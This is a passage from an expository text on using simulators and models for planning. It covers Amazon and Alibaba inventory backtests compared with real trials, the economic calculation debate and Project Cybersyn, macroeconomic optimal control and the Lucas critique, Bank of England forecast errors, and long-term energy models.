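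| Units ordered in week 1 | Stock at start of week 2 | Sold in week 2 | Left over | Sales minus purchases, both weeks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 (the real order) | 7 | 7 | 0 | 120 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 140 |
| 20 | 22 | 12 | 10 | 80 |

If leftover stock is worth nothing, as Madeka and colleagues assumed in their tests, ordering 10 units would have been best, and this could be determined without trying that order.

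The comparison is valid only if the recorded demand would have been the same under every order. That is plausible here, since 12 people want the product in week 2 whether the warehouse holds 7 units or 22. Economists call inputs that do not respond to the plan *exogenous*. Madeka and colleagues also treat the selling price as exogenous, because price matching ties it to what competitors charge. The bus office's problem was harder because it needed to know how riders respond to a fare and could not learn this from its records. In the replay, only the stock responds to the order, and the change can be calculated by addition and subtraction.

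Errors also grow very little in such a simulator. If the opening stock count is wrong by 3 units, the count a week later is wrong by at most 3, and a stockout removes the error because the true and simulated counts both reach zero. In the error-growth bound, the sensitivity L is therefore never above 1. Errors in demand don't build up either, since each week's figure comes from the records, not from the previous step of the rollout.

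Madeka and colleagues prove that a replay can evaluate many plans at once. Let N be the number of products, T the number of weeks, K the number of plans and R the range of possible rewards in one week. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average simulated reward per product is close to its expected value for every plan:

error ≤ R × T × √(log(2K/δ) / 2N)

With 80,000 products, 1,000 plans and δ = 0.05, the error is at most 0.8 percent of R × T. With a million plans, this bound rises only to about 1 percent, so searching many more plans adds little error. However, the proof assumes that products are independent. A recession lowers demand for most of them together, and then 80,000 products from the same two years provide much less evidence than the formula implies.

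### How the backtests compared with the trials

A *backtest* tests a plan on past records that were not used to train it. Madeka and colleagues trained their neural network on 104 weeks of data for 80,000 products and backtested it on the last 19 weeks of the data set. They compared it with the *newsvendor rule*, a classical method that forecasts demand and orders enough to balance the cost of running out against the cost of leftovers. On a scale where perfect knowledge of the future scores 100, the newsvendor rule scored 65.5 and the network scored 79.3, which is 21 percent better. A simple adjustment to the newsvendor rule raised its score to 74.3, achieving nearly two-thirds of the network's gain.

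In the trial, Amazon randomly assigned 10,000 products to the new system or the existing one for 26 weeks. It held about 12 percent less stock of the products on the new system, give or take 6 percentage points, with no detectable change in revenue. That saving is useful, but it differs from what the backtest predicted.

*Learning an Inventory Control Policy with General Inventory Arrival Dynamics* (Andaz, Eisenach and colleagues, 2023) reported the same trial with slightly different figures, along with two trials of a successor.

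| Change compared with the existing system | First system | Successor, first trial | Successor, second trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward (sales minus purchases) | not detectable | +3.5% | +2.7% |
| Stock held | −15.2% | +11.1% | +3.3% |
| Units ordered | +31.1% | −7.2% | not detectable |
| Sales | not detectable | +3.4% | +1.8% |

The successor's gain in the backtest was 17.8 percent, about five times the better of its two trial results. The backtest's 95 percent confidence interval ran from 16.9 to 18.7 percent, but it covers only chance variation between products, not simulator error.

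Part of the gap may arise because the existing system in the trials was probably better than the newsvendor rule used as the baseline in the backtests. *Neural Coordination and Capacity Control for Inventory Management* (Eisenach, Ghai and colleagues, 2024) used Amazon's production rule as the baseline in a later backtest. The learned system's advantage was only 2.1 percent when the simulated runs began with Amazon's actual stock. That is much closer to the trial results, although the data came from different years.

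The simulator predicted stock levels better. When Andaz and colleagues simulated the first trial in their improved simulator, the real change in stock fell within the simulated range. They chose the system for the last trial because backtests suggested it would hold about as much stock as the existing one, and in the trial it held 3.3 percent more. Someone choosing between two ordering systems could rely on these backtests for the direction of the effect, but not for a profit figure to use in a budget.

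*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system trained on replayed histories now orders every product that Alibaba itself sells on its Tmall platform. In a 2024 pilot, the average time a unit spent in stock fell by 9.5 days relative to other imports. But Alibaba had picked products with serious stock problems for the pilot, and products picked at their worst tend to improve anyway. After the main rollout in April 2025, the reduction was 1 day for imports and 2 days for domestic products, with no distinguishable change in stockouts. Too few products remained on the old system for a direct comparison, so Alibaba estimated these reductions by simulating what the old system would have done. They are more representative than the pilot result, but they depend on the accuracy of that simulation.

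### When the inputs respond to the order

**Stockouts hide demand.** In the example, the sales record for week 2 shows 7 sales, although 12 customers wanted the product. If a planner replays the week with a demand of 7, ordering 10 units earns 90 and ordering 5 earns 120. The replay therefore makes the small order that caused the stockout look better.

Amazon corrects for this with page views. Suppose 140 people viewed the product's page while it was in stock and 7 of them bought it, which is 1 in 20. If another 100 viewed it after it sold out, Amazon adds 5 missing sales, which gives the right total of 12. This method assumes that the later visitors were just as likely to buy, which might not be true if some were checking repeatedly for new stock. Alibaba instead extrapolates from the time of day when the product ran out. Xie and colleagues reasonably take the system's success as a sign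 that these estimates are good enough, but it doesn't show how accurate they are.

The first Amazon simulator assumed that suppliers always deliver the full amount, but they may send only 75 units of an order for 100, or split the order into several shipments. This might explain how the first system ordered 31 percent more units without selling more or building up stock. Andaz and colleagues trained a second model to predict how much of an order arrives, and when, based on its size. In their backtest, a system trained with this model earned about 8 percent more than one trained assuming full delivery.

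The simulator now had to predict a response to the plan, so accuracy on past orders was no longer enough. Andaz and colleagues used the last trial to check the delivery model on orders from both the old and new systems. Its errors were about the same for both, which is good evidence that it still worked after the ordering rule changed.

Andaz et al. and Eisenach et al. both still take the purchase cost from the records, whatever the size of the order. In the example, ordering 10 units is better than ordering 5 only if the supplier charges less than 8 per unit. If the larger order raises the unit cost from 6 to 9, it earns 110 instead of 140, and ordering 5 becomes the better choice. A shop that buys a small share of a supplier's output can probably ignore its effect on the price, but a company the size of Amazon can't always do so.

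Products compete for warehouse space, so stocking too many garden chairs can leave no room for heaters. Eisenach and colleagues use a neural network, called the *coordinator*, to set an internal price for storage each week. The ordering system subtracts that price from a product's reward for every unit stored. When space is short, the price rises and the system orders less of the products that earn least for the space they take up.

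Testing the coordinator was difficult because Amazon has many products but only one history of warehouse capacity. The researchers therefore generated 100 artificial histories with sudden rises and falls, as when a warehouse opens or closes. On average, the learned system with the coordinator exceeded the storage limit by 2.4 percent, compared with 5.3 percent for a conventional combination, and earned slightly more. The researchers assumed that every product takes up the same space, and left a test against real capacity histories for future work.

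### From a company to an economy

For a national planner, most of the inputs that make a replay accurate would no longer be exogenous, because the plan would affect them. If a ministry orders more tractors, the tractor factories need more steel, and their workers earn more and buy more food. Replaying last year's steel demand would be wrong because the plan changes that demand. People's expectations may also change, which is the central point of the Lucas critique in macroeconomics. With only one economy to learn from (N = 1) and 1,000 plans, the bound on the replay's error is more than twice the full range of possible rewards, so the bound doesn't guarantee any accuracy.

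*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) summarises the main positions in the calculation debate, an argument among economists about national planning that began long before anyone could simulate it. Ludwig von Mises argued that common ownership of factories, land and machines would remove the market prices that people need to compare ways of producing things. If one bridge design uses more steel and another uses more labour, a planner without prices for both can't easily tell which design wastes less. Amazon's planner doesn't have this problem, because its score is sales minus purchases and the prices come from markets outside the company.

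Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set the prices itself. It would announce a price for steel, let the managers of state firms decide how much to make and use, and then raise the price if there was a shortage or lower it if there was a surplus. Amazon's storage coordinator applies this idea on a small scale, setting a price centrally that guides thousands of separate decisions. But Amazon can train the coordinator on thousands of simulated weeks before relying on it. Lange's board would have to experiment on the real economy, where demand might change before the price settled.

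Friedrich Hayek thought that both sides had misunderstood the problem. The calculation would be possible if someone had all the data, but the data do not exist in one place. A foreman may know that a certain machine works well only after a slow start, and may never have put this into words. Much of this knowledge would also be out of date by the time an office collected it. Prices let people act on one another's knowledge without sharing it, since a factory that finds a cheaper method can offer a lower price. Fernández Salguero adds a qualification from the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who regard Hayek's market as an algorithm that works well only with suitable institutions and enough competition, not as proof that markets should be left alone.

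### Planning by computer and Project Cybersyn

The modern case for planning starts from how easy the arithmetic has become. Leonid Kantorovich showed that production planning can be written as an optimisation problem. Solving it also gives a value for each scarce resource, and these values can serve some of the functions of prices, which partly answers Mises. In the 1990s Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell proposed using computers to plan a whole economy in physical units and hours of labour.

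Such plans usually rely on Wassily Leontief's *input-output* equation:

x = Ax + d

Here x is the total output of each industry, d is what final users want, and A is how much of each product each industry uses per unit of its own output. If power stations use a fifth of all electricity and households want 80 units, total output must be 100 units, because 0.2 × 100 + 80 = 100. Fernández Salguero's program ran the calculations for 2,600 industries in less than a hundredth of a second.

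This answers the objection that the equations are too big to solve, but not Hayek's objection, because somebody still has to find out the input requirements in A and the demand in d. Firms also change A whenever they substitute one material for another or invent a new process, and the plan itself may lead them to do so.

In the early 1970s, under President Salvador Allende, the British management theorist Stafford Beer worked with a Chilean team on *Project Cybersyn*, a system for managing the country's nationalised industry. Factories sent figures by telex, and a computer program checked them for unusual changes. The team built a prototype operations room where officials could see the results. Fernández Salguero, citing Eden Medina's history of the project, describes it as a feedback system in which people made the decisions and passed only some problems to a higher level. It did not try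 to compute one best plan for the country.

The remaining part of Cybersyn was CHECO, an economic simulator that the government hoped to use to test policies. It was still experimental when the military coup of September 1973 ended the project. Officials had already used the telex network to keep supplies moving during a truck owners' strike in 1972. But the government never used CHECO to choose a policy, so nobody learned whether it could predict a policy's effects.

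### Sunstein's argument and possible replies

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, disputes the view, now held by some scholars and policymakers, that AI could overcome the lack of information that defeated earlier planners. In a working paper summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, he mainly argues that some outcomes depend on too many interacting causes for anyone to collect the necessary data. He cites a challenge in which 160 research teams used machine learning and years of data on families with unmarried parents to predict how those families would fare. By his account, their models did "only slightly better" than chance. Another of his examples is whether two people will fall in love, which may depend on their childhoods and on that morning's weather.

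Sunstein accepts that AI would do better if it could "know everything about everything", and that with rich enough data it might give accurate probability ranges. These ranges may narrow as AI improves, but Sunstein expects them to stay too wide to help much with some problems.

One reply is that planners seldom need to predict how one person's life will go. Suppose each of 10,000 households has a 5 percent chance of needing a new boiler next year. Nobody can tell which households will need one, but the total will probably be between about 455 and 545. This works only if the households are independent. If people copy their neighbours, as they do with music or political opinions, the total can be as hard to predict as the individual. Sunstein's point about social influence is therefore a stronger objection to planning than the example about love.

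A probability range can also be enough to act on. Suppose a shop buys a product for 6, sells it for 10 and gets nothing for leftovers. Under the newsvendor rule, it should order enough to have a 40 percent chance of meeting all demand. The shop will often be wrong, but each mistake is small and it can order again next week. If a government chooses the wrong pension system, the mistake is much larger and harder to correct.

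Unpredictability is a problem for markets too, since an investor who builds a factory is also betting on the future. It counts against central planning in particular only if markets cope with it better. They may well, because firms make different bets and one bad forecast does not commit everybody. But that is a claim about institutions, and examples of things AI can't predict are not enough to support it.

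### A simulated contest between a planner and a market

In a 2026 paper, Fernández Salguero tries to compare the institutions directly. The paper describes a program that creates artificial economies with 150 industries and tests three ways of running them. In the first, a planner estimates demand with some error, solves Leontief's equation and gives priority to essential goods. In the second, a market, 140 firms respond to prices over ten periods. The third, a "meta-market", adds smoother prices and more reserve supply. The program scores each system on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, corruption and environmental damage, and repeats the scoring with 25 sets of weights.

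The planner outperformed both the market and the meta-market every time. Its average loss was 0.10 in the ten main economies, compared with 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market, and the results were similar in five further economies. A search for conditions that would make the planner lose to the meta-market found none, but it was limited to 18 steps in each of five cases. In a simulated fuel crisis, the planner left 8 percent of essential demand unmet, compared with 78 percent for the market.

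Most of the paper is about why these results show so little. The program assigns firms to industries at random, so the chance that a given industry gets none of the 140 firms is (149/150)^140, or 39 percent. In one typical economy, 61 of the 150 industries had no firm, and none could enter, however high the price rose. The planner, however, sets an output target for every industry, so the market's huge shortages largely result from how the program was set up. Fernández Salguero ran it on 100 more economies and the planner won in all of them, but this could not correct the flaw because every run shared it.

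The planner had other advantages. The program gave it the true production network, while the market's firms did not have to buy their inputs through that network. The planner's information about local conditions came from the program's hidden data, which assumes away much of Hayek's objection. The scoring also counted the planner's total output as if all of it could go to final users. In the electricity example, households would receive all 100 units, including the 20 that the power stations consume. The program set the planner's violations of people's rights to zero before the comparison began, and it gave only the planner a rule for protecting essential supplies.

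The program also did not test the "polycentric" planning in the title, in which regions and industries would make many of their own decisions, because its planner is a single central algorithm. Fernández Salguero proposes a new version in which planners and firms face the same production network, firms can enter empty industries, and an independent team designs some of the test economies after the competing systems are final. Fernández Salguero expects that the planner would probably no longer win every time in that version.

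## Macroeconomic models and the attempt to steer economies with them

Governments in market economies have mostly tried to influence national measures such as inflation and unemployment, rather than plan the output of every industry. They do this by adjusting a few instruments, such as tax rates, public spending and interest rates. From the 1960s, many used *macroeconometric models* to help choose the settings. These models are sets of equations fitted to the national accounts, the official record of a country's income, output and spending.

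One equation might link household spending to income. Suppose the accounts imply that households spend half of every extra pound they earn on domestic goods. If the government spends an extra £1 billion, its suppliers earn that billion and spend £500 million, the people who receive that spend £250 million, and so on. National income rises by £2 billion in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …). A ministry that wants to raise income by £4 billion should therefore spend an extra £2 billion, provided that the estimate of one half is correct and households still spend that share after the ministry acts.

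### From a model to a recommended path

Finding good policy settings by hand is slow when a model has hundreds of equations and several instruments. *Optimal control*, which engineers use to steer rockets, can calculate them instead. The user supplies the model and a *loss function*, which assigns a penalty to each undesirable outcome, and the computer looks for the path of instrument settings with the smallest total penalty.

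Suppose inflation is 4 percent and the target is 2. In the model, the 2-point gap persists unless the central bank acts, and each point of extra interest rate takes half a point off inflation within a year. High interest rates also cost jobs, so the loss over two years is

loss = x₁² + x₂² + 0.25 × (r₁² + r₂²)

where x is the gap at the end of each year and r is the extra interest rate during it. The calculation starts from the last year. Whatever gap x₁ the bank inherits, its best choice for the second year turns out to be r₂ = x₁, which leaves a loss of x₁²/2. A gap at the end of the first year therefore costs x₁² then and half as much again later, so the first-year problem is to minimise 1.5 × (2 − 0.5r₁)² + 0.25r₁². The answer is r₁ = 2.4. The bank raises the interest rate by 2.4 points in the first year, keeps it 0.8 points up in the second, and brings inflation down to 2.8 and then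 2.4 percent. The loss is 2.4, compared with 8 for doing nothing and 4 for closing the whole gap in the first year.

Doubling the weight on interest rates lowers the first-year increase from 2.4 to 1.8 points. Data cannot determine that weight, because it represents how much inflation a society will tolerate to save jobs.

In Britain, the Labour MP Jeremy Bray, who had published his own application of optimal control to the British economy, repeatedly asked ministers about the method. The Treasury proposed an advisory committee in October 1975, according to Hansard (1975), the record of debates in Parliament. In the same parliamentary answer, the Treasury admitted that it had no adequate forecasting model of the monetary sector. British prices rose by about 24 percent that year.

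R. J. Ball, the principal of the London Business School, chaired the committee, and its members included James Mirrlees, who later won a Nobel prize. Its task, according to Hansard's *Committee on Policy Optimisation*, was to review the state of optimal control in macroeconomics and advise whether the Treasury could use it and would gain by it. The committee reported in April 1978. Hall, Harnett and Stephenson (1988), in *Optimal control of stochastic non-linear models*, summarise three main objections to optimal control: economists are unsure which model is right, a suitable loss function is hard to identify, and people change their behaviour when policy changes. The Treasury responded by planning three new research posts, giving its academic advisers a larger role and continuing to study the method, according to Hansard's *Policy Optimisation*.

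Ten years later, Hall and colleagues, writing for the Bank of England, thought that the main remaining objection was uncertainty about the true structure of the economy. Their experiment addressed an easier problem, random shocks. They used the Bank's model, which had about 600 variables, to find the government spending that would keep the balance of payments at zero from 1988 to 1990. The first path, computed assuming no shocks, had a typical miss of 20 in a simulation without shocks. Averaged over 500 simulations with random shocks, it missed by 71, because the shocks don't cancel out in a nonlinear model. The researchers estimated this effect, recomputed the path and reduced the average miss to 11, with only small changes in spending. This is a real improvement for a planner who trusts the model, but they tested the plan on the same equations they had used to compute it, so the exercise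 couldn't have exposed a structural error.

### The Lucas critique

The American economist Robert Lucas had set out the objection about changing behaviour in a 1976 paper, and economists now call it the *Lucas critique*. The relationship between inflation and unemployment makes a good example:

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (sustainable unemployment − actual unemployment)

The sustainable unemployment rate is the rate at which inflation stays steady. When unemployment is lower, firms compete for workers, and wages and prices rise faster than people expected. Suppose inflation has long been close to 2 percent, everybody expects it to stay there, and a government decides to hold unemployment 2 points below the sustainable rate. A model fitted to the past treats expected inflation as a constant 2 percent. If each point below the sustainable rate adds half a point of inflation, the model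 predicts inflation of 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 percent for as long as the plan lasts, which many voters would accept in return for the jobs.

After a year of 3 percent inflation, however, people may expect 3 percent. The same low unemployment then produces 4 percent inflation, and 5 percent the year after.

| Inflation under the plan | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If people always expect 2% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
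| If people expect last year's inflation | 3% | 4% | 7% | 12% |

The models make the same predictions for the first year, so a one-year trial could not distinguish between them. The old data could not either, because the previous year's inflation was always close to a constant 2 percent.

Adding last year's inflation to the equation helps less than it seems to. Suppose that under past governments, half of any inflation above 2 percent disappeared within a year. People would reasonably expect half of last year's excess to continue, and a model fitted to those years would give that excess a coefficient of 0.5. The model predicts that inflation under the new plan will level off at 4 percent, where half of the 2-point excess carries over each year and low unemployment adds another point. But the excess used to fade because governments let it. Once people notice that it no longer fades under the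 new plan, they expect more of it to continue, and the coefficient rises towards 1. Lucas's general point was that such coefficients depend partly on the old policy, so a planner can't assume they will hold under a new one.

This plan also changes the fitted equation for expectations, whereas an intervention in Judea Pearl's sense changes only one equation. If people understood the plan completely, no steady rate of inflation would be possible. Expected and actual inflation would have to be equal, and in the model they are equal only when unemployment is at its sustainable rate.

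How much the Lucas critique matters in practice seems to depend on how unusual the policy is. Thomas Sargent studied four hyperinflations of the 1920s and found that they ended abruptly once governments reformed their budgets and central banks. A model in which people expect last year's inflation to continue would have predicted a long and painful decline in inflation. But Neil Ericsson and John Irons reviewed the published evidence in 1995 and found little sign that the critique had mattered for the equations economists had tested. Glenn Rudebusch showed in 2005 that plausible changes in the US Federal Reserve's behaviour would shift the coefficients of fitted models too little for the usual tests to detect.

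So an old-fashioned model may be good enough for deciding whether to raise interest rates by a quarter of a percentage point. It is less likely to be good enough for an AI planner that searches for policies much better than the existing ones, since many of the policies it considers will never have been tried.

Economists responded to the critique mainly by building models from things that should not change with policy, such as preferences and technology, and by letting the simulated households and firms take policy into account when they form expectations. The critique still applies to these dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models if their basic assumptions change with policy. In many of them, each firm has a fixed chance of changing its price in any quarter, but real firms tend to change prices more often when inflation is high. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Juan Rubio-Ramírez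 estimated in 2007 that this chance had drifted over time along with inflation. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer found in 2003 that some models with forward-looking expectations were less stable than the older models they were meant to improve on. Agent-based models drop the assumption of well-informed expectations, but the behaviour their rules describe can also change with policy.

### How strongly to act when the effect is uncertain

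Even if people's behaviour stays the same, a planner rarely knows exactly how strongly a policy instrument affects the economy. If the model is linear, the penalty for missing a target grows with the square of the miss, and the only uncertainty is about random shocks, the planner can ignore that uncertainty. The shocks add the same amount to the expected loss whatever the planner does. Economists call this *certainty equivalence*. William Brainard showed in 1967 that it fails when the planner is uncertain about the effect of the policy itself.

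Suppose a government wants to raise national income by £10 billion. Each extra £1 of spending raises income by £1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the government spends u, the expected squared miss is

(u − 10)² + 0.25u²

The first term is the square of the average shortfall, and the second is the variance, which grows with the size of the intervention. Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(u − 10) + 0.5u = 0, so u = 8. The government should spend 80 percent of what it would spend if it were certain of the effect. Spending 10 hits the target on average but has an expected squared miss of 25, while spending 8 reduces this to 4 + 16 = 20. For an effect with mean b and standard deviation σ, the fraction is b²/(b² + σ²), which has the same form as the shrinkage formula for the scores of plans.

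Brainard also showed that planners should usually use several instruments rather than one. If the government has two instruments like this one, with independent errors, it should spend about 4.4 on each, which lowers the expected squared miss to about 11.

Hall and colleagues proposed something similar for large models, a penalty on using instruments whose effects are uncertain. They wrote that in most models of the 1980s, economists knew the effects of government spending fairly well, while the effects of interest rates were enormously uncertain. Ordinary optimal control ignores this difference and may rely heavily on interest rates just because they have large effects in the model. They described this form of model exploitation decades before anyone trained a controller inside a simulated video game.

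Brainard's rule applies to doubts about the instrument's effect, although it is sometimes read as a general case for caution. Doubts about how a problem will develop if left alone can justify a stronger response. In the two-year example, suppose that the inflation gap might shrink or grow on its own in the second year, so that the share carried over has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A larger gap at the end of the first year now also means more uncertainty in the second, so the best first-year increase rises from 2.4 to about 2.5 points. Ulf Söderström made this argument about uncertain inflation persistence in 2002. A planner may also have reason to make a large change in the interest rate because it reveals more about the rate's effect than a small one.

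Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent's *robust control* goes further by not assigning probabilities to the model's errors. The planner imagines an opponent who pushes the economy away from the model's prediction to do as much harm as possible, but who is penalised for each push. In a single year of the same example, with a gap of 2 points, the best interest rate increase without an opponent is 2 points. Now suppose the opponent can add w to the gap, with a penalty of 2w². If the bank leaves a gap of g, the opponent maximises (g + w)² − 2w² by choosing w = g, which doubles the gap. The net loss is then (2g)² − 2g² = 2g² instead of g², so the bank should give any remaining gap twice the weight and raise the interest rate by about 2.7 points instead of 2.

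The result depends on how heavily the method penalizes the opponent's pushes and on where the opponent can interfere. If the penalty is small, the planner prepares for absurd disasters, and if it is large, the method turns back into ordinary optimal control. Hansen and Sargent suggest setting the penalty so that the worst case would be hard to distinguish from the model with the available data. If the opponent could weaken or reverse the effect of the interest rate itself, caution might become the safer choice again. A planner therefore has to know what kind of error to fear before using any of these rules to decide how strongly to act.

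### The forecast errors after 2021

The inflation that followed the pandemic tested the models used by central banks in most rich countries. The Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. The table gives the root mean squared errors, in percentage points, of inflation forecasts made one year ahead, using figures from *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024). This measure is a kind of average error that gives extra weight to large errors.

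| Forecaster | 2015–2019 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Spring 2021 to autumn 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bank of England | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| European Central Bank | 0.67 | 0.96 | 4.99 |
| Bank of Canada | 0.41 | 1.30 | 3.07 |
| Average of outside forecasters of UK inflation | 0.62 | 1.25 | 4.67 |

The large forecast errors followed five years of small ones, with no warning. The outside forecasters' errors came at the same times and in the same direction as the Bank's, with a correlation of 0.97, so comparing forecasters would have been a poor way to detect the problem. Bernanke thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable and saw little reason to single out the Bank.

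Inflation peaked at 11.1 percent in October 2022, about 8 percentage points above the Bank of England's August 2021 forecast. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) attributes about half of the miss to energy prices and most of the rest to other global prices. Staff estimated the energy share by rerunning their models with the energy prices that actually followed. That share was mainly scenario error, because the Bank takes its path for energy prices from financial markets, and traders had not anticipated Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

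After the peak, the Bank's medium-term forecasts were repeatedly too low. Higher prices had led workers to win higher wages, which raised prices further, and the standard models did not capture this process well. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, reduced the errors by raising the forecasts by hand to allow for it. These errors look much more like structural error, but the division between the two kinds is uncertain because it comes from simulations with the Bank's own models.

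Critics think the Bank could have adapted sooner. Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting* suggests that it relied too much on "anchored expectations", the idea that people would keep expecting low inflation whatever happened to prices. This is close to the first row of the table for the Lucas example. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the failures but also blame slow reactions. One forecast that is too low may be bad luck, but a run of them, each further off than the last, suggests that the trend has changed. Their paper shows that a forecaster can use such a run to estimate the new trend. Bernanke likewise warned that adjusting the previous forecast a little each quarter, with judgements added to cover the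 models' weaknesses, can hide a change in the structure of the economy.

Rules about what to assume can also make forecasts wrong. In February 2021 the Bank's convention was to follow announced government policy, so its forecast left out an extension that most people expected to the furlough scheme, which paid the wages of workers sent home. The government extended the scheme soon afterwards, and unemployment was lower than forecast. In November 2022, partly because of the outside conditions it had assumed, the Bank predicted a long, mild recession that never happened.

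Even so, the Bank's own evaluation found that its forecasts over the past decade were at least as accurate as those from statistical models, the average outside forecaster, and its main DSGE model (COMPASS) run without human judgement. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), an academic study, also found the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate compared with common benchmarks. But these comparisons do not measure how much inflation would have changed if interest rates had been different, which is what a planner most needs to know. On that question, the Bank's evaluation offers only some evidence that higher interest rates affected the economy faster than in the past.

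### Scenarios, policy paths and AI

Bernanke's most serious criticism was that some of the Bank's key software was out of date and staff often had to carry results from one model to another by hand. This left them little capacity to run alternative scenarios, and so to compare plans. He recommended replacing COMPASS or thoroughly rebuilding it, modelling inflation expectations from evidence instead of assuming they stay anchored, and publishing scenarios alongside the main forecast.

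By January 2026 the Bank had kept COMPASS but improved its treatment of energy, and had adjusted how quickly interest rates take effect in its policy simulations. It had also lowered the status of the main forecast from the committee's "best collective judgement" to a baseline that most members consider reasonable.

Bank of England staff still use optimal control. For the February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report*, they computed the path of Bank Rate, the Bank's main interest rate, that would minimise a loss from missing the inflation target, output above or below what the economy can sustain, and abrupt rate changes. The path reached 3.4 percent at the end of 2027. Three simple rules, applied in the same model to the same outlook, gave 2.9, 3.2 and 3.7 percent, and the optimal path fell to 3.0 percent in a scenario with weaker demand. Given this spread, the results are more useful for discussion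 than as instructions, and the Bank stresses that they are not mechanically linked to its decisions.

War in the Middle East soon made all of these paths obsolete. In April, Reuters (2026) reported, the Bank replaced its single forecast with three scenarios. In the least inflationary one, inflation peaked at just over 3.5 percent at the end of the year. Actual inflation had already reached 3.5 percent in September, compared with about 2 percent in the February projection. The November issue of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecasts inflation of around 5 percent by the middle of 2027. The committee raised Bank Rate to 4 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for that quarter in February's optimal path.

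The November report again has a central projection, along with two scenarios. In one, energy prices jump again and wages and other prices follow strongly. In the other, demand weakens enough to stop wages and other prices from following. Under the simulated policy rules, interest rates would be higher in the first case and, eventually, lower in the second. Bank staff are therefore watching pay and firms' pricing to learn which case is developing, and the committee can change course at its next meeting. This is replanning in the sense used for robots, although interest rates take many months to have their full effect. The report also warns that people may react more strongly to high energy prices than they used to, because inflation has already reached levels at which they have become more responsive in the past. This is a practical concession to Lucas, since it accepts that the size of the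 reaction depends on people's recent experience.

Central banks use machine learning mostly for supporting work, such as estimating the current quarter's growth from early data or sorting large amounts of text. Researchers have also trained AI planners to set interest rates in simulation. In a 2021 paper for Germany's Bundesbank, Natascha Hinterlang and Alina Tänzer fitted a neural network to US data from 1987 to 2007 and used reinforcement learning to find an interest rate rule in that simulated economy. The best rules reduced the central bank's loss by more than 43 percent. Hinterlang and Tänzer assumed that the fitted equations would stay the same under the new rule, which the Lucas critique disputes, so the gain in a real economy could be much smaller.

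Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces such assumptions to a difference in habits. Reinforcement learning researchers usually have their own simulator and can simulate any plan millions of times. Economists mostly have records of choices that people made for reasons the data don't show, and much of their work is working out which causes they can identify from those records. A central bank that trains an AI planner can run unlimited simulations, but it still has to build the simulator from one country's history.

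## Energy, climate and water plans that span decades

A central bank can correct a wrong interest rate a few weeks later, but a gas power station runs for 30 years or more, and a dam for much longer. Planning them requires assumptions about conditions much further ahead than anyone could have tested a model's predictions. If a model fits 20 years of records and then correctly predicts the next five, its predictions have been tested only five years ahead. Testing them 40 years ahead would take as long as a 40-year plan itself, so the results would come too late to guide it.

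### How an energy model picks the cheapest path

An *energy systems model* represents the power stations, fuels, grids and energy demand of a country or continent. The modeller enters the cost of each technology in each future year, the expected demand, and limits such as a cap on carbon emissions. A program then searches for the investments that minimise

total cost = Σ (investment + fuel + upkeep in year t) / (1 + r)^t

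while meeting demand in every period and staying within the limits. The discount rate r makes later costs count for less. At 5 percent, a cost of 100 in 40 years' time counts as 14 today, so mistakes about the distant future affect the choice less than mistakes about the next decade.

Suppose electricity costs 60 per unit from a new gas plant and 80 from a new solar farm, and ignore the fact that solar farms produce nothing at night. If the modeller expects solar costs to fall by 2.6 percent a year, solar becomes cheaper after 11 years, and the plan calls for gas plants until then. If solar costs actually fall by 15 percent a year, solar becomes cheaper after two years. Most of the gas plants in the plan would then be a mistake, and they would still be running decades later.

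In 2022, Rupert Way and colleagues compared 2,905 projections of solar costs for 2010 to 2020 with actual costs. The average projected fall was 2.6 percent a year and none exceeded 6 percent, but costs fell by 15 percent a year. Over the decade, costs fell by 80 percent, compared with 23 percent at the average projected rate. Solar capacity also grew faster than expected. In 2009, the International Energy Agency projected 244 gigawatts worldwide by 2030, and the world passed that figure in 2016.

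A wrong assumption about the cost of solar power can change which investments a plan favors. *Cost optimal scenarios of a future highly renewable European electricity system* (2018) describes a least-cost model in which solar supplied half of Europe's electricity once its capital cost fell to 40 percent of the original assumption. A system without power lines between countries cost 30 percent more than one with the best grid, but only 18 percent more when solar was 70 percent cheaper. A planner who overestimates the price of solar may therefore overestimate how much new power lines would save.

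Solar panel prices fell partly because factories that made more panels learned to make them more cheaply. A model that treats future prices as an outside condition, with fixed values, omits this mechanism, which is a structural error rather than a scenario error. The model therefore leaves out a benefit of buying panels early, which is that early purchases help to bring the price down.

Projections can also be too optimistic. Elder and colleagues point out that biofuels, hydrogen and carbon capture feature prominently in modelled plans, although their actual use depends on land, infrastructure and public acceptance, which the models only partly represent. A program that minimises cost also tends to select technologies whose costs the modeller has underestimated, an effect known as the optimizer's curse.

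A retrospective test can help separate these errors. The modeller reruns an old model with the actual inputs, as the Bank of England did with energy prices, and any remaining error came from the model's structure. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues recommended this method, according to *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization* (2020). Evelina Trutnevyte used hindsight similarly in 2016, when she compared Britain's electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with the cheapest paths it could have taken. The real system cost 9 to 23 percent more, depending on the assumptions. Governments and companies evidently do not minimise the nation's energy costs, so a model that assumes they do will mispredict what they build, even with perfect inputs.

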